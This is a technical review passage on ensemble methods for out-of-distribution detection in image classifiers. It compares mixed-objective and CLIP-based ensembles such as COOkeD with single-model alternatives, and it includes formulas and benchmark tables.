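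The best architecture for a same-architecture ensemble depends on the OOD score. With the energy score, single DenseNets had a slightly lower average FPR95 than single ResNet-50s (56.2% compared with 57.9%). The DenseNets' average was about 25 points lower with RankFeat, but the ResNet-50s' average was about 8 points lower with GradNorm. Researchers therefore have to choose the same-architecture ensemble for comparison separately for each score, using OOD datasets that they leave out of the final test.

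A proper test would also need many more networks. Among pairs of DenseNets, FPR95 on iNaturalist had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points with the energy score. If mixed pairs vary as much, detecting a true one-point difference at roughly two standard errors would take about 25 independently trained pairs of each kind. Testing a single combination of two designs would therefore require about 100 ImageNet networks.

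## Varying the training objective or the training data

Training an ensemble's networks with different objectives or data might remove shared errors that remain when only the architecture differs, because the objective and the data determine what a network has to learn. For example, a ResNet and a transformer trained on the same labelled pictures of dogs can both lower their loss by associating grass with dogs. A network trained to match pictures with captions is more likely to learn to tell wolves from dogs, because the captions mention both.

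In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) tested which differences between image classifiers make their errors differ most. Using a pool of 82 models, they paired a ResNet-50 with other models and counted the ImageNet pictures that only one of the two classified correctly. The count was lowest when the models differed only in random seed, and it increased with differences in hyperparameters, architecture, training objective and training data, in that order. Most of the comparisons used models with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so differences in accuracy do not explain the trend.

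The ResNet-50's most different partner was ALIGN, a model trained on captioned images. The ResNet-50 was 76.5% accurate and ALIGN 75.5%, but together they reached 83.4%. The ResNet-50 was better than CLIP, a model similar to ALIGN, on animals and other natural classes, but worse on man-made objects. Partners with a different architecture also specialised somewhat, but not in particular groups of classes.

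These results have two limits. Only two models differed in their objective alone, and the models with different training data usually had a different objective too. The errors were also made on known classes, so they may not predict errors in detecting new ones.

Other studies of what networks learn give mixed support. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared 64 vision models and found that those with the same objective formed the clearest groups. Architecture and size did not appear to be major factors in how consistent the similarities were across datasets. The paper also describes the opposing hypothesis that strong models converge on similar representations whatever their objective. In *Exploring new ways* (2023), Wald, Ulrich and colleagues trained networks to have dissimilar intermediate features, which raised the ensemble's accuracy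 but only slightly reduced the overlap between its members' errors.

### Measuring whether two networks learned the same features

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble*, use two measures to argue that ensemble members trained with different random seeds learn nearly the same features, so combining them would help little.

The **loss barrier** shows whether two sets of weights, $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$, lie in the same low region of the loss landscape. Since reordering a network's filters changes its weights but not its output, the method first reorders one network to match the other as closely as possible. It then moves in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and records how far the loss rises:

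$$B = \max_{0\le\alpha\le1} L\big((1-\alpha)\Theta_A + \alpha\Theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\Theta_A) + L(\Theta_B)\big)$$

The **Self-Coupling Index** compares features instead of weights:

1. Use a small sample of training pictures to fit a linear map that turns the second network's features into the first network's.
2. Apply the map to the second network's features for the test pictures, both ID and OOD.
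3. Match the two sets of feature vectors so that the total distance between matched vectors is as small as possible.
4. Measure how much of the matching pairs a picture with itself.

An index near 1 means that the two networks' features are almost interchangeable. These are the values for ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with three objectives, which are explained below:

| Objectives of the two networks | Loss barrier | Self-Coupling Index |
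|---|---|---|
| Both cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Both SupCon | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Both SimCLR | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Cross-entropy and SupCon | 2.12–2.15 | 0.20–0.21 |
| Cross-entropy and SimCLR | 2.34–2.36 | 0.09 |
| SupCon and SimCLR | 2.32–2.35 | 0.09–0.11 |

A classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30, so a loss barrier of that size means that at some point on the line between the two networks' weights, the network is no better than guessing. Training two networks on different random 80% samples of the data did not make their features much less alike, so getting different features from different data requires more than resampling the same images.

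However, networks with similar features can differ in how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs. The DenseNets that Fang and colleagues trained from different seeds had very different FPR95s, and combining four of them improved detection. The index values show that the objective matters more than the seed, but not whether it matters more than the architecture, because Xu and colleagues calculated the index only between networks of the same architecture.

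### Three objectives and one architecture

The Multi-Comprehension Ensemble has three members with the same architecture and training pictures but different objectives. One uses cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and another uses SupCon, a contrastive loss that pulls pictures of the same class together in feature space. The third uses SimCLR, which does not use labels and pulls together two altered copies of the same picture while pushing different pictures apart. To choose members from a larger pool, Xu and colleagues propose minimising the members' average classification loss plus a multiple of their average Self-Coupling Index, which again weighs strength against similarity.

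The ensemble averages the members' feature vectors and computes a single OOD score from the result. The vectors must have the same number of dimensions, which a shared architecture guarantees. Xu and colleagues argue that the vectors do not cancel out, even though their features mean different things in different networks, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost at right angles to each other.

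The effect on the nearest-neighbour distance is easy to work out. If $\bar z$ is the average of the features $z_1$ and $z_2$, the distance between pictures $x$ and $x'$ is

$$\lVert \bar z(x)-\bar z(x')\rVert^2 = \tfrac14\lVert d_1\rVert^2 + \tfrac14\lVert d_2\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\, d_1\cdot d_2$$

where $d_m = z_m(x)-z_m(x')$. When $d_1$ and $d_2$ are nearly at right angles, the last term almost vanishes. Two pictures are then close only if they are close in both networks. Suppose a wolf lies near a husky in one network and near a collie in the other. Each network alone would find a close neighbour, but the averaged features might not, because neither dog is close in both.

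The table gives results in per cent on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18s and the nearest-neighbour distance. The far-OOD columns show means over five datasets, and CIFAR-100 is the near-OOD data. Three of the published means do not match the results on the individual datasets, so the table uses means recalculated from those results.

| Members | FPR95, far | AUROC, far | FPR95, near | AUROC, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
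| One, cross-entropy | 30.8 | 94.2 | 56.8 | 88.7 |
| One, SimCLR | 37.3 | 92.3 | 62.4 | 90.0 |
| One, SupCon | 11.1 | 97.9 | 37.4 | 92.6 |
| Three, cross-entropy | 27.8 | 94.6 | 53.4 | 89.2 |
| Three, SimCLR | 39.0 | 90.6 | 68.5 | 88.4 |
| Three, SupCon | 9.3 | 98.1 | 36.7 | 92.5 |
| One of each | 5.6 | 98.7 | 23.4 | 94.5 |

The proper control is the ensemble of three SupCon networks, since SupCon is the best single objective. The mixed ensemble's FPR95 on the near-OOD data is 13 points lower than the control's, although two of the mixed ensemble's members are much weaker detectors. No test of OOD detection has shown as large a gain over a matched control from mixing architectures.

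The far-OOD gain is less certain. Two SupCon networks had an FPR95 of 12.3%, worse than one or three, which suggests that differences of a few points could come from the particular networks used. Adding a cross-entropy network to a SupCon network raised the AUROC only from 97.93% to 97.95%. The Self-Coupling Index also did not predict which pair would do best. SimCLR and SupCon have a lower index than cross-entropy and SupCon, but both pairs had an FPR95 of about 9.4%. Cross-entropy and SimCLR are about as dissimilar as any pair, but their FPR95 was 25.0% because neither is a strong detector.

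The choice of score again had a large effect. The same mixed ensemble had a far-OOD FPR95 of 39.8% with the maximum softmax probability and 23.2% with energy. A single SupCon network with the nearest-neighbour distance did better than either.

On ImageNet-1K, the mixed ensemble of three ResNet-50s trained with different objectives had an average FPR95 of 30.7%, compared with 35.7% for three SupCon ResNet-50s and 38.5% for one. It did much better on iNaturalist (15.4% against 28.9%) but worse on SUN (43.0% against 38.7%). ZODE's average on the same four datasets was slightly lower, at 28.1%, but it used five networks, including both convolutional networks and transformers. One of them was a contrastive ResNet-50 with the same results as the single SupCon network.

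Xu and colleagues also combined three vision transformers pretrained in different ways. FPR95 fell from 38.2% for an ordinary transformer to 30.6%, but most of the gain came from the Textures dataset, and they did not test three transformers with the same pretraining.

### CLIP, zero-shot classification and linear probes

Ensemble members can differ more if they also learn from different data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which makes this easy because it is already trained. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector. During pretraining on a very large collection of captioned images from the internet, it learned to produce similar vectors for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar vectors for mismatched images and captions.

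In **zero-shot classification**, CLIP sorts pictures into classes without being trained on those classes. The designer writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder turns each description into a vector. CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and each class's vector, multiplies it by 100 and applies the softmax. If a picture has similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22 with three classes, the logits are 28, 25 and 22, and the top class gets a probability of 0.95. Without the factor of 100, the probabilities would be 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32, and a zero-shot member would hardly influence an average with other classifiers.

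Zero-shot detection works in the same way. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the pioneering method, maximum concept matching (MCM), which compares an image with descriptions of the in-distribution classes and flags it as out-of-distribution if none fits well.

A **linear probe** keeps CLIP's image encoder fixed and trains a single new layer on the labelled ID images to turn the encoder's features into class logits. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) compared 25 pretrained feature extractors. On benchmarks built around ImageNet, a linear probe on the large CLIP ViT-H had a mean AUROC 7.3% higher than retraining the whole encoder. Retraining may discard general knowledge that is not needed for the ID classes but helps to recognise other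 things.

### COOkeD: averaging three kinds of classifier

COOkeD, by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, averages the class probabilities of a standard classifier, a linear probe and zero-shot CLIP:

$$p_{\text{ens}}(k\mid x) = \tfrac13\big(p_{\text{cls}}(k\mid x) + p_{\text{probe}}(k\mid x) + p_{\text{zero}}(k\mid x)\big)$$

The method uses the ensemble entropy as its OOD score, weights all three members equally, and requires no OOD examples. The probe and the zero-shot classifier share one image encoder, so each image passes through only two large networks. Because the method averages probabilities rather than features, the networks can differ in size and design.

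Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared this score with alternatives, using four standard classifiers and four CLIP models. Entropy did better than the maximum of the averaged probabilities on far-OOD data. Averaging each member's maximum probability did worst, which they attributed to the fact that it does not reflect disagreement between members.

The next table gives the AUROCs, in per cent, of the members and the full ensemble on near-OOD data. The classifier is a ResNet-18, the CLIP model is the medium-sized ViT-B-16, and the score is the maximum softmax probability.

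| ID data | Classifier | Probe | Zero-shot | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.2 | 79.9 | 74.0 | 84.3 |
| ImageNet-1K | 77.7 | 76.9 | 75.1 | 82.2 |
| Satellite images | 94.9 | 96.3 | 72.5 | 94.3 |
| Textures | 71.5 | 80.7 | 59.6 | 77.7 |

On ImageNet-1K, the three members are about equally strong, and the ensemble beats the best one by 4.6 points. On satellite images and textures, zero-shot CLIP is more than 20 points behind the probe, and the ensemble does worse than the probe alone. As before, a weak member can make the ensemble worse, even when the members are trained differently.

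Humblot-Renaux and colleagues present consistency as the main benefit of combining approaches, since each approach alone does badly on some dataset. This is a good reason to combine members when the designer cannot test them in advance. A designer who knows that the pictures are textures would do better to use the probe alone.

### Mixed architectures compared with COOkeD

One of their experiments is also relevant to architecture. It compares COOkeD with ensembles of standard classifiers, including a vision transformer (ViT). For CIFAR-100, the networks learned from crowd workers' labels, about 40% of which were wrong. The score is entropy, and each AUROC is the mean of the near-OOD and far-OOD results, in per cent.

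| Members | CIFAR-100, noisy labels | Textures | ImageNet-1K | Trained parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 77.90 | 81.23 | 79.24 | 11.7 |
| Three ResNet-18s | 81.13 | 83.34 | – | 35.1 |
| ResNet-18 and ViT | 83.52 | 86.27 | 82.93 | 98.3 |
| ResNet-50 and ViT | 85.14 | 87.11 | 84.35 | 112.1 |
| ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT | 85.03 | 85.82 | 84.00 | 123.8 |
| Probe alone | 76.91 | 88.71 | 80.72 | 0.5 |
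| Probe, ResNet-18 and zero-shot CLIP | 84.04 | 87.95 | 84.08 | 12.2 |

With noisy labels, an ensemble of three different architectures beat an ensemble of three ResNet-18s by 3.9 points. The ResNet-50 and the ViT are also larger than a ResNet-18, and the table has no results for either of them alone or for an ensemble of ViTs. The gain could come from better individual networks, from networks that make different errors, or from both.

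The results hint that the strength of individual members matters. Removing the ResNet-18, a weak member, from the group of three improved AUROC on all three datasets, even though it left the ensemble smaller and less varied in architecture.

COOkeD's AUROC was about a point lower than the best mixed-architecture ensemble's on noisy CIFAR-100, slightly lower on ImageNet-1K and slightly higher on textures. COOkeD trained about a tenth as many parameters because CLIP was already trained. Replacing CLIP ViT-B-16 with the larger ViT-L-14 raised COOkeD's AUROC on noisy CIFAR-100 from 84.04% to 88.13%. This gain from a stronger member of the same general design was larger than the difference between using three identical architectures and three different ones.

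### When a better score does more

On standard ImageNet-1K, a single network did better than COOkeD. SCALE, a method that rescales the activations of an already trained network, had an average AUROC of 88.94% with a ResNet-50. COOkeD, with the same kind of ResNet-50, reached 84.88% with CLIP ViT-B-16 and 88.48% with ViT-L-14. (The benchmark's leaderboard lists 92.73% for a method called CombOOD, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues had trouble reproducing its results.)

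The ResNet-50 alone, scored by maximum softmax probability, had an AUROC of 80.63%. Switching to SCALE added 8.3 points, while adding two CLIP-based members and switching to entropy added 4.3. The two improvements may be compatible, since SCALE could score the standard classifier inside an ensemble, but the published experiments do not test this combination.

COOkeD did better than SCALE on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, with an AUROC of 87.4% to 81.2% when it used ViT-B-16. It also classifies ID pictures more accurately, which a new OOD score cannot do. On ImageNet-1K, accuracy rose from 76.2% for the ResNet-50 to 79.8% with ViT-B-16 and 83.0% with ViT-L-14.

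### Choosing the image–text model

CLIP is now one of several image–text models, and they are not interchangeable. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared CLIP with two newer models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, all at the same nominal size (B/16). The ranking of zero-shot detectors on one dataset did not transfer to others. For example, the order of CLIP and SigLIP2 mostly reversed when the ID data changed from handwritten digits to 200 ImageNet classes. The models have similar image encoders, so much of the difference probably comes from their training methods and data. A designer who picks a CLIP-like ensemble member because it did well on ImageNet may therefore be choosing the wrong one for another task.

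A model's accuracy only partly predicts how well it detects out-of-distribution inputs. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) found that among zero-shot models trained on data from the same source, the more accurate ones were also better detectors, but this relation differed between sources. Retraining CLIP on the in-distribution classes raised accuracy but sometimes made detection worse.

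Recent detectors are also designed to extract more information from a single image–text model. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) combines the outputs of selected intermediate layers, which improved detection even though the early layers were weak on their own. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) uses only ID data and avoids "negative" prompts, which describe things outside the ID classes, because detectors built on such prompts depend on how well the prompts are chosen.

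COOkeD's comparisons support this concern. NegLabel, which adds words unlike the ID class names, beat MCM on ImageNet-1K with ViT-B-16 (83.9% against 80.1%) but did worse on near-OOD textures (an AUROC of 55.0% against 61.8%).

### Is a class still unseen if CLIP's training data contained it?

Pictures of wolves are OOD for a network trained only on CIFAR-10, because the training data contain none. They are almost certainly not OOD for CLIP, because its pretraining data came from the internet, where captioned photographs of wolves are common. Wolves count as "unseen" for CLIP only because the designer left them off the list of classes.

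*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, calls this problem OOD information leakage and considers some overlap inevitable when the test classes are common objects. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (2021) states that its method uses no samples of the OOD classes before deployment. This is true of the method's own training but cannot be confirmed for CLIP's training.

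CLIP's developers checked for a narrower problem, copies of test pictures in the pretraining data. They detected no overlap for nine of 35 datasets, and the largest overlap was 21.5%. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) summarises the results for datasets that COOkeD also uses. About 5% of CIFAR-100 overlapped, which improved CLIP's accuracy on that dataset, while ImageNet had no significant overlap. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) argues that this check was not rigorous and that overlap explains part of CLIP's robustness to changes in appearance. Removing duplicates would not make a class unfamiliar to CLIP, since it could still learn what wolves look like from other photographs of them.

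It is unclear how much this knowledge inflates detection results. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* measured the distance between various ID datasets and YFCC, a photograph collection used to pretrain CLIP, and found no clear correlation between this distance and detection performance. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, because the distance between whole datasets may not reflect whether CLIP has learned a particular class.

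The same objection applies to some ordinary classifiers. Several of the networks in COOkeD's CIFAR-100 tests started from ImageNet weights, and one of the near-OOD datasets, Tiny ImageNet, consists of ImageNet pictures. Starting a ResNet-18 from those weights instead of from scratch raised COOkeD's AUROC on Tiny ImageNet from 87.0% to 88.7%. But it raised AUROC on Textures by more, from 84.4% to 89.8%, so the gain on Tiny ImageNet may not come from having learned the test classes.

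Whether the overlap matters depends on the detector's purpose. If a system has to reject every animal except the ten it can classify, CLIP's knowledge of other animals is a legitimate advantage. If the system has to notice something that hardly anyone has photographed, such as a new kind of manufacturing defect, good results on common objects are weak evidence that it will work. Comparing COOkeD with an ensemble trained only on ID pictures also mixes the effect of the ensemble method with the effect of CLIP's far larger training set.

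The survey recommends testing on specialised material such as tissue samples and satellite images. COOkeD partly does this with a satellite test, in which zero-shot CLIP reached only 72.5% on near-OOD classes while the probe, using the same image encoder, reached 96.3%. CLIP's lower score evidently came from its class descriptions, since its image features were good enough to separate the new classes.

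## Comparing the ensemble with a single model

On ImageNet-1K, a single ResNet-50 with the SCALE score detected OOD images better than COOkeD's ensemble of three classifiers. A designer deciding whether to use an ensemble therefore needs to compare it with other single-model methods as well as its own members.

### Three rivals and their costs

It is easier for an ensemble to beat its average member than its best one. For log loss, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the averaged probabilities do at least as well as the members do on average. On ImageNet, ZODE's FPR95 was almost 11 points lower than its members' average, but only about 8 points lower than its best member's. Researchers should pick the best member on validation data. If they pick it on the test data, its result is partly luck, and the ensemble looks less useful than it is.

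The third comparison is with a single model from outside the ensemble. Researchers can match its accuracy to the ensemble's to see whether the ensemble does anything that a better single network would not, or give it the same computing budget to see which of the two is worth building.

Suppose a network takes 10 hours to train, has 10 million parameters and classifies a picture in 5 milliseconds. The table compares it with five copies of itself and with one larger network that has five times the training time, parameters and classification time.

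| Cost | One network | Five copies | One larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (hours) | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Forward passes per picture | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Delay on one processor (ms) | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Delay on five processors (ms) | 5 | 5 | 5 to 25 |

Comparing five copies of a network with one copy gives the ensemble five times the resources. A single larger network might use the same resources better. The ensemble has a practical advantage, though, because its networks can run at the same time, while the layers of a single network have to run in order.

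Measured times follow roughly the same pattern. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) took 2,136 seconds to train one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 21,363 seconds to train ten. Computing predictions and uncertainty took 1.5 seconds with one network and 11.4 seconds with ten. In *Courtroom Analogy*, Yoon and Kim (2026) measured 12.5 milliseconds per batch of 64 images for one VGG-16, a plain convolutional network, and 34.9 milliseconds for five. Prediction time can therefore grow more slowly than the number of networks, so the number of forward passes is only a rough guide to it.

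### Disagreement at equal uncertainty

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks of similar accuracy. They tested two common explanations for the success of ensembles. One is that disagreement between members signals unfamiliar data in a way no single network can. The other is that varied predictions make an ensemble more robust when the data change.

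For the first test, they measured the uncertainty of a prediction as

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

This is zero when one class has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. The mean of a set of squares exceeds the square of their mean by exactly the variance, so the uncertainty of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m) + \sum_k \text{Var}_m(p_{m,k})$$

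The first part is the members' average uncertainty and the second is their disagreement, as in the entropy decomposition. If two members output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their average uncertainty is 0.18 and their variance is 0.32. These add up to 0.5, the uncertainty of the averaged prediction (0.5, 0.5).

If disagreement carries its own signal, members should disagree more on shifted pictures than on ID pictures even when their average uncertainty is the same. Abe and colleagues checked this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members of one architecture. Their shifted data came from three sources:

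- CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are newer test sets, collected in the same way as the originals.
- CINIC-10 has the classes of CIFAR-10 but takes its pictures from ImageNet.
- CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C contain artificially corrupted pictures.

Variance was higher on shifted data overall, as earlier work had reported. But with the members' average uncertainty held fixed, variance was almost the same on in-distribution and shifted pictures. In every case, the remaining difference was either a few per cent at most or not statistically significant.

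A made-up example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose easy pictures have a variance of 0.02 and hard ones 0.15, whether or not they are shifted. If 20% of the ID pictures are hard, their mean variance is 0.046. If 50% of the shifted pictures are hard, their mean variance is 0.085. The mean variance nearly doubles just because more of the pictures are hard, and each member's own uncertainty would have identified the hard pictures anyway.

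Abe and colleagues therefore advise caution in treating disagreement as a measure of what the model has not learned. Disagreement may still be informative in principle. In a case where they could carry out exact Bayesian inference, which weighs all models by how well they fit the data, the variance was higher on OOD data even after they accounted for noise. Separately trained networks evidently approximate exact inference poorly.

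### Four ResNet-18s or one wider network

Variance also measures how much an ensemble improves on its average member. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better:

$$B(p, y) = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For every picture,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m B(p_m, y) - B(\bar p, y) = \sum_k \text{Var}_m(p_{m,k})$$

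(The published formula has the two terms on the left in the opposite order, which would make the variance negative.)

Suppose the first class is the correct one. The two members above then have Brier scores of 0.02 and 1.62, with a mean of 0.82. The averaged prediction scores 0.5, which is 0.32 better than that mean, and this gain equals the variance. The first member alone would have scored far better than the ensemble on this picture, but we couldn't have known that without the label.

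Abe and colleagues found that ensembling a network and enlarging it mostly helped on the same pictures, which suggests that disagreement doesn't reflect something only an ensemble can provide. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one WideResNet-18-4, a network with wider layers. The two had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. For each picture, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

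Some correlation is expected because both gains are measured from the same ResNet-18, and when that network is badly wrong about a picture, almost any better model will improve on it. The controls are therefore more informative than the correlations. The ensemble's gains resembled the wider network's about as closely as one would expect the gains of two equally good ensembles, or two equally good single networks, to resemble each other. Comparing VGG-11 ensembles with the same wider network gave a similar result on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10.

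Abe and colleagues conclude that disagreement among the members is an estimate of the improvement to expect from a network with more capacity. If the members disagree on a picture, a bigger network would probably classify it better.

### Effective robustness

The second test uses effective robustness, a measure introduced by Taori and colleagues. Across many networks, accuracy on ID data predicts accuracy on shifted data closely. Let $\beta(a)$ be the shifted accuracy that this trend predicts for a network with ID accuracy $a$. Then

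$$\text{effective robustness} = a_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(a_{\text{ID}})$$

Suppose networks with an ID accuracy of 90% typically reach 75% on shifted data, and each further point of ID accuracy adds 1.5 points of shifted accuracy. If an ensemble of such networks reaches 92% ID accuracy and 78% shifted accuracy, it beats its members by three points on the shifted data. But its effective robustness is zero, because a single network with 92% ID accuracy would also be expected to reach 78%.

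Abe and colleagues established the trend using 137 CIFAR-10 networks with 32 architectures and 78 ImageNet networks, each with a different architecture. They then added ensembles of four networks with the same architecture, which followed the same line as the single networks. All the fitted lines had correlations above 0.84, and their coefficients differed by at most 1%.

They also found no advantage for ensembles in log loss, the Brier score or calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of correct answers. The trend for log loss was less linear than the others. They left out one standard calibration measure because its values on ID and shifted data were hardly related, so there was no trend to compare against.

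Mixed-architecture ensembles did no better by this standard. Abe and colleagues sorted the 137 and 78 networks into bins by ID accuracy and drew four at random from each bin, so the members of each ensemble were about equally accurate and none was held back by a much weaker network. These ensembles also followed the single-model trend, as did three methods that imitate an ensemble within one network.

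This is the broadest test of mixed designs so far, but it leaves two possibilities open. First, a mixed ensemble could gain more accuracy than a same-architecture one by moving further along the line, which would be a real benefit but not effective robustness. Second, carefully chosen ensembles could behave differently from the randomly drawn ones tested here. The larger lead of Zaidi and colleagues' searched ensembles on corrupted CIFAR pictures might be effective robustness, but they did not compare the ensembles with the trend for single networks.

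### What the test leaves open about new classes

The main limitation of these experiments is that all the shifted datasets contain only classes from the training data. The experiments therefore cover covariate shift, but do not directly test whether an ensemble is better than a single model at detecting new classes.

The finding about disagreement probably holds for datasets with new classes. Xia and Bouganis used such datasets and also found similar disagreement on ID and OOD pictures with the same average entropy.

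The finding about effective robustness is harder to extend to OOD detection, since accuracy is undefined for an image that belongs to none of the classes. Researchers would have to plot AUROC against ID accuracy for many single networks and see whether ensembles lie above the trend. That trend may be loose, since Fang and colleagues' five DenseNets were almost equally accurate but differed considerably in how well they detected OOD inputs. A single model that is as accurate as an ensemble is therefore not necessarily as good a detector.

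Abe and colleagues also expect many of their results to depend on the members being large networks that can fit their training data almost perfectly. They do not extend the results to ensembles of simpler models such as decision trees.

### The case for ensembling anyway

Although a single network can match an ensemble, Abe and colleagues note that training one to do so is not always straightforward. They call ensembling a reliable "black box" way to improve a network on both in-distribution and shifted data.

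A designer with a working ResNet-18 can train four more with the same settings and expect some improvement. Designing a larger network may require a new learning rate, regularisation and training time, and the first attempt may fail. The five copies can also train in parallel, and a failed run loses only a fifth of the work.

This defence concerns convenience and dependability, and it does not change the main finding. Abe and colleagues still see only practical reasons to prefer an ensemble to a well-chosen single model. They suggest choosing whichever performs better with a fixed number of parameters or amount of computation. Earlier studies do not settle which that is. Abe and colleagues cite cases in which a large network performed about as well as an ensemble with a similar number of parameters, while *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) cites work suggesting that scaling and ensembling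 have different advantages at equal size.

### BatchEnsemble and the ordinary deep ensemble

In BatchEnsemble, member $i$ rescales the shared weight matrix $W$ with two short vectors, $r_i$ and $s_i$:

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top$$

The symbol $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need 1,048,576 weights. A four-member BatchEnsemble needs 266,240, less than 2% more than one network. It saves memory but not computation, because every member still processes the picture.

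In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues compared the two kinds of ensemble with a single network and MC-dropout. All four methods used ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and the OOD data were images of house numbers. The table gives mean percentages over five random seeds, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | ID accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 89.3 ± 2.4 | 31.8 ± 7.1 |
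| MC-dropout | 93.6 ± 0.1 | 88.4 ± 0.9 | 32.4 ± 1.9 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8 ± 0.1 | 88.8 ± 2.0 | 29.7 ± 6.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2 ± 0.1 | 92.4 ± 1.1 | 19.9 ± 2.4 |

The deep ensemble did best on every measure. Its AUROC interval slightly overlaps the single network's, but their FPR95 intervals are clearly separate. BatchEnsemble was barely distinguishable from the single network.

The likely reason is that BatchEnsemble's members hardly differed. On house numbers, mutual information was 0.277 for the deep ensemble and 0.010 for BatchEnsemble. Zamyatin and colleagues also trained four-member ensembles of small networks on handwritten digits. The BatchEnsemble members gave almost identical labels on in-distribution, corrupted and out-of-distribution pictures, and their weights pointed in nearly the same direction.

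Wen and colleagues, who developed BatchEnsemble, had earlier reported better results with larger networks and much longer training. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of that improvement came from the larger networks, but they did not repeat the tests at that scale.

Their experiment shows that separate training matters. However, it compared the deep ensemble only with ResNet-18s, and a single network given the ensemble's full training budget might have performed as well.

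### MoDEX: one pass against five networks

MoDEX (Mixture of Dirichlet Experts), the method of Yoon and Kim, is a single network that imitates a panel of experts. An ordinary classifier outputs one set of class probabilities. MoDEX outputs a distribution over many possible sets, which lets it express doubt about the probabilities themselves. It uses Dirichlet distributions, a standard family for this purpose, and combines one for each class:

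$$p(\pi \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_k(x)\, \text{Dir}\big(\pi \mid \alpha(x) + \tau_k(x)\, e_k\big)$$

$\pi$ is a possible set of class probabilities. All experts share the evidence $\alpha(x)$, and $\tau_k(x)$ is the extra support that expert $k$ adds for class $k$ ($e_k$ is 1 for class $k$ and 0 elsewhere). The weights $\omega_k(x)$ measure how plausible each expert is for this picture. One shared network computes all three quantities in a single pass, and the additions increased the number of parameters by 0.9% on CIFAR-10.

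The OOD score is the total variance of $\pi$. It adds the uncertainty within each expert to the disagreement between experts, so it can be high even when the experts agree.

Yoon and Kim compared MoDEX with five separately trained networks, using VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), expressed as a percentage, with in-distribution (ID) images as the positive class.

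| Method | Accuracy | AUPR, house numbers | AUPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks | 92.55 | 84.77 | 89.15 |
| MoDEX | 92.46 | 91.58 | 89.28 |

MoDEX did clearly better than the ensemble of five networks on house numbers, and their near-OOD results on CIFAR-100 were practically equal. MoDEX took 13.9 milliseconds per batch, while the ensemble took 34.9.

These percentages are not comparable with AUROCs, because a random detector's AUPR equals the share of positive inputs. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and 26,032 house numbers, that share is 28% when ID is positive and 72% when OOD is. When CIFAR-100 replaces the house numbers, it is 50% either way.

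MoDEX also differs from the five networks in its training loss and its score, so part of the lead on house numbers may come from the score. An ensemble of MoDEX networks might also do better than a single one.

The ablations support the view that a strong single model needs careful design. When Yoon and Kim removed two regularisation terms from the training loss, AUPR on house numbers fell to 79.5%, with a spread of 11.4 points between runs. The plain ensemble would have been a better choice than this version.

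### Credal prediction with one network or ten

A credal predictor gives a set of plausible probability distributions for each picture instead of just one. A wider set indicates greater uncertainty. Researchers usually build the set by training several networks and taking the range of their predictions.

Hofman and colleagues get a set from one trained network by a method they call decalibration:

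1. Take the logit of one class and add the same constant $t$ to it for every training picture.
2. Calculate how much this changes the likelihood of the training labels.
3. Find the lowest and highest values of $t$ that keep the likelihood at or above a fraction $\alpha$ of the original.
4. Apply these two shifts to a new picture to get the lowest and highest plausible probability of the class.
5. Repeat for each class.

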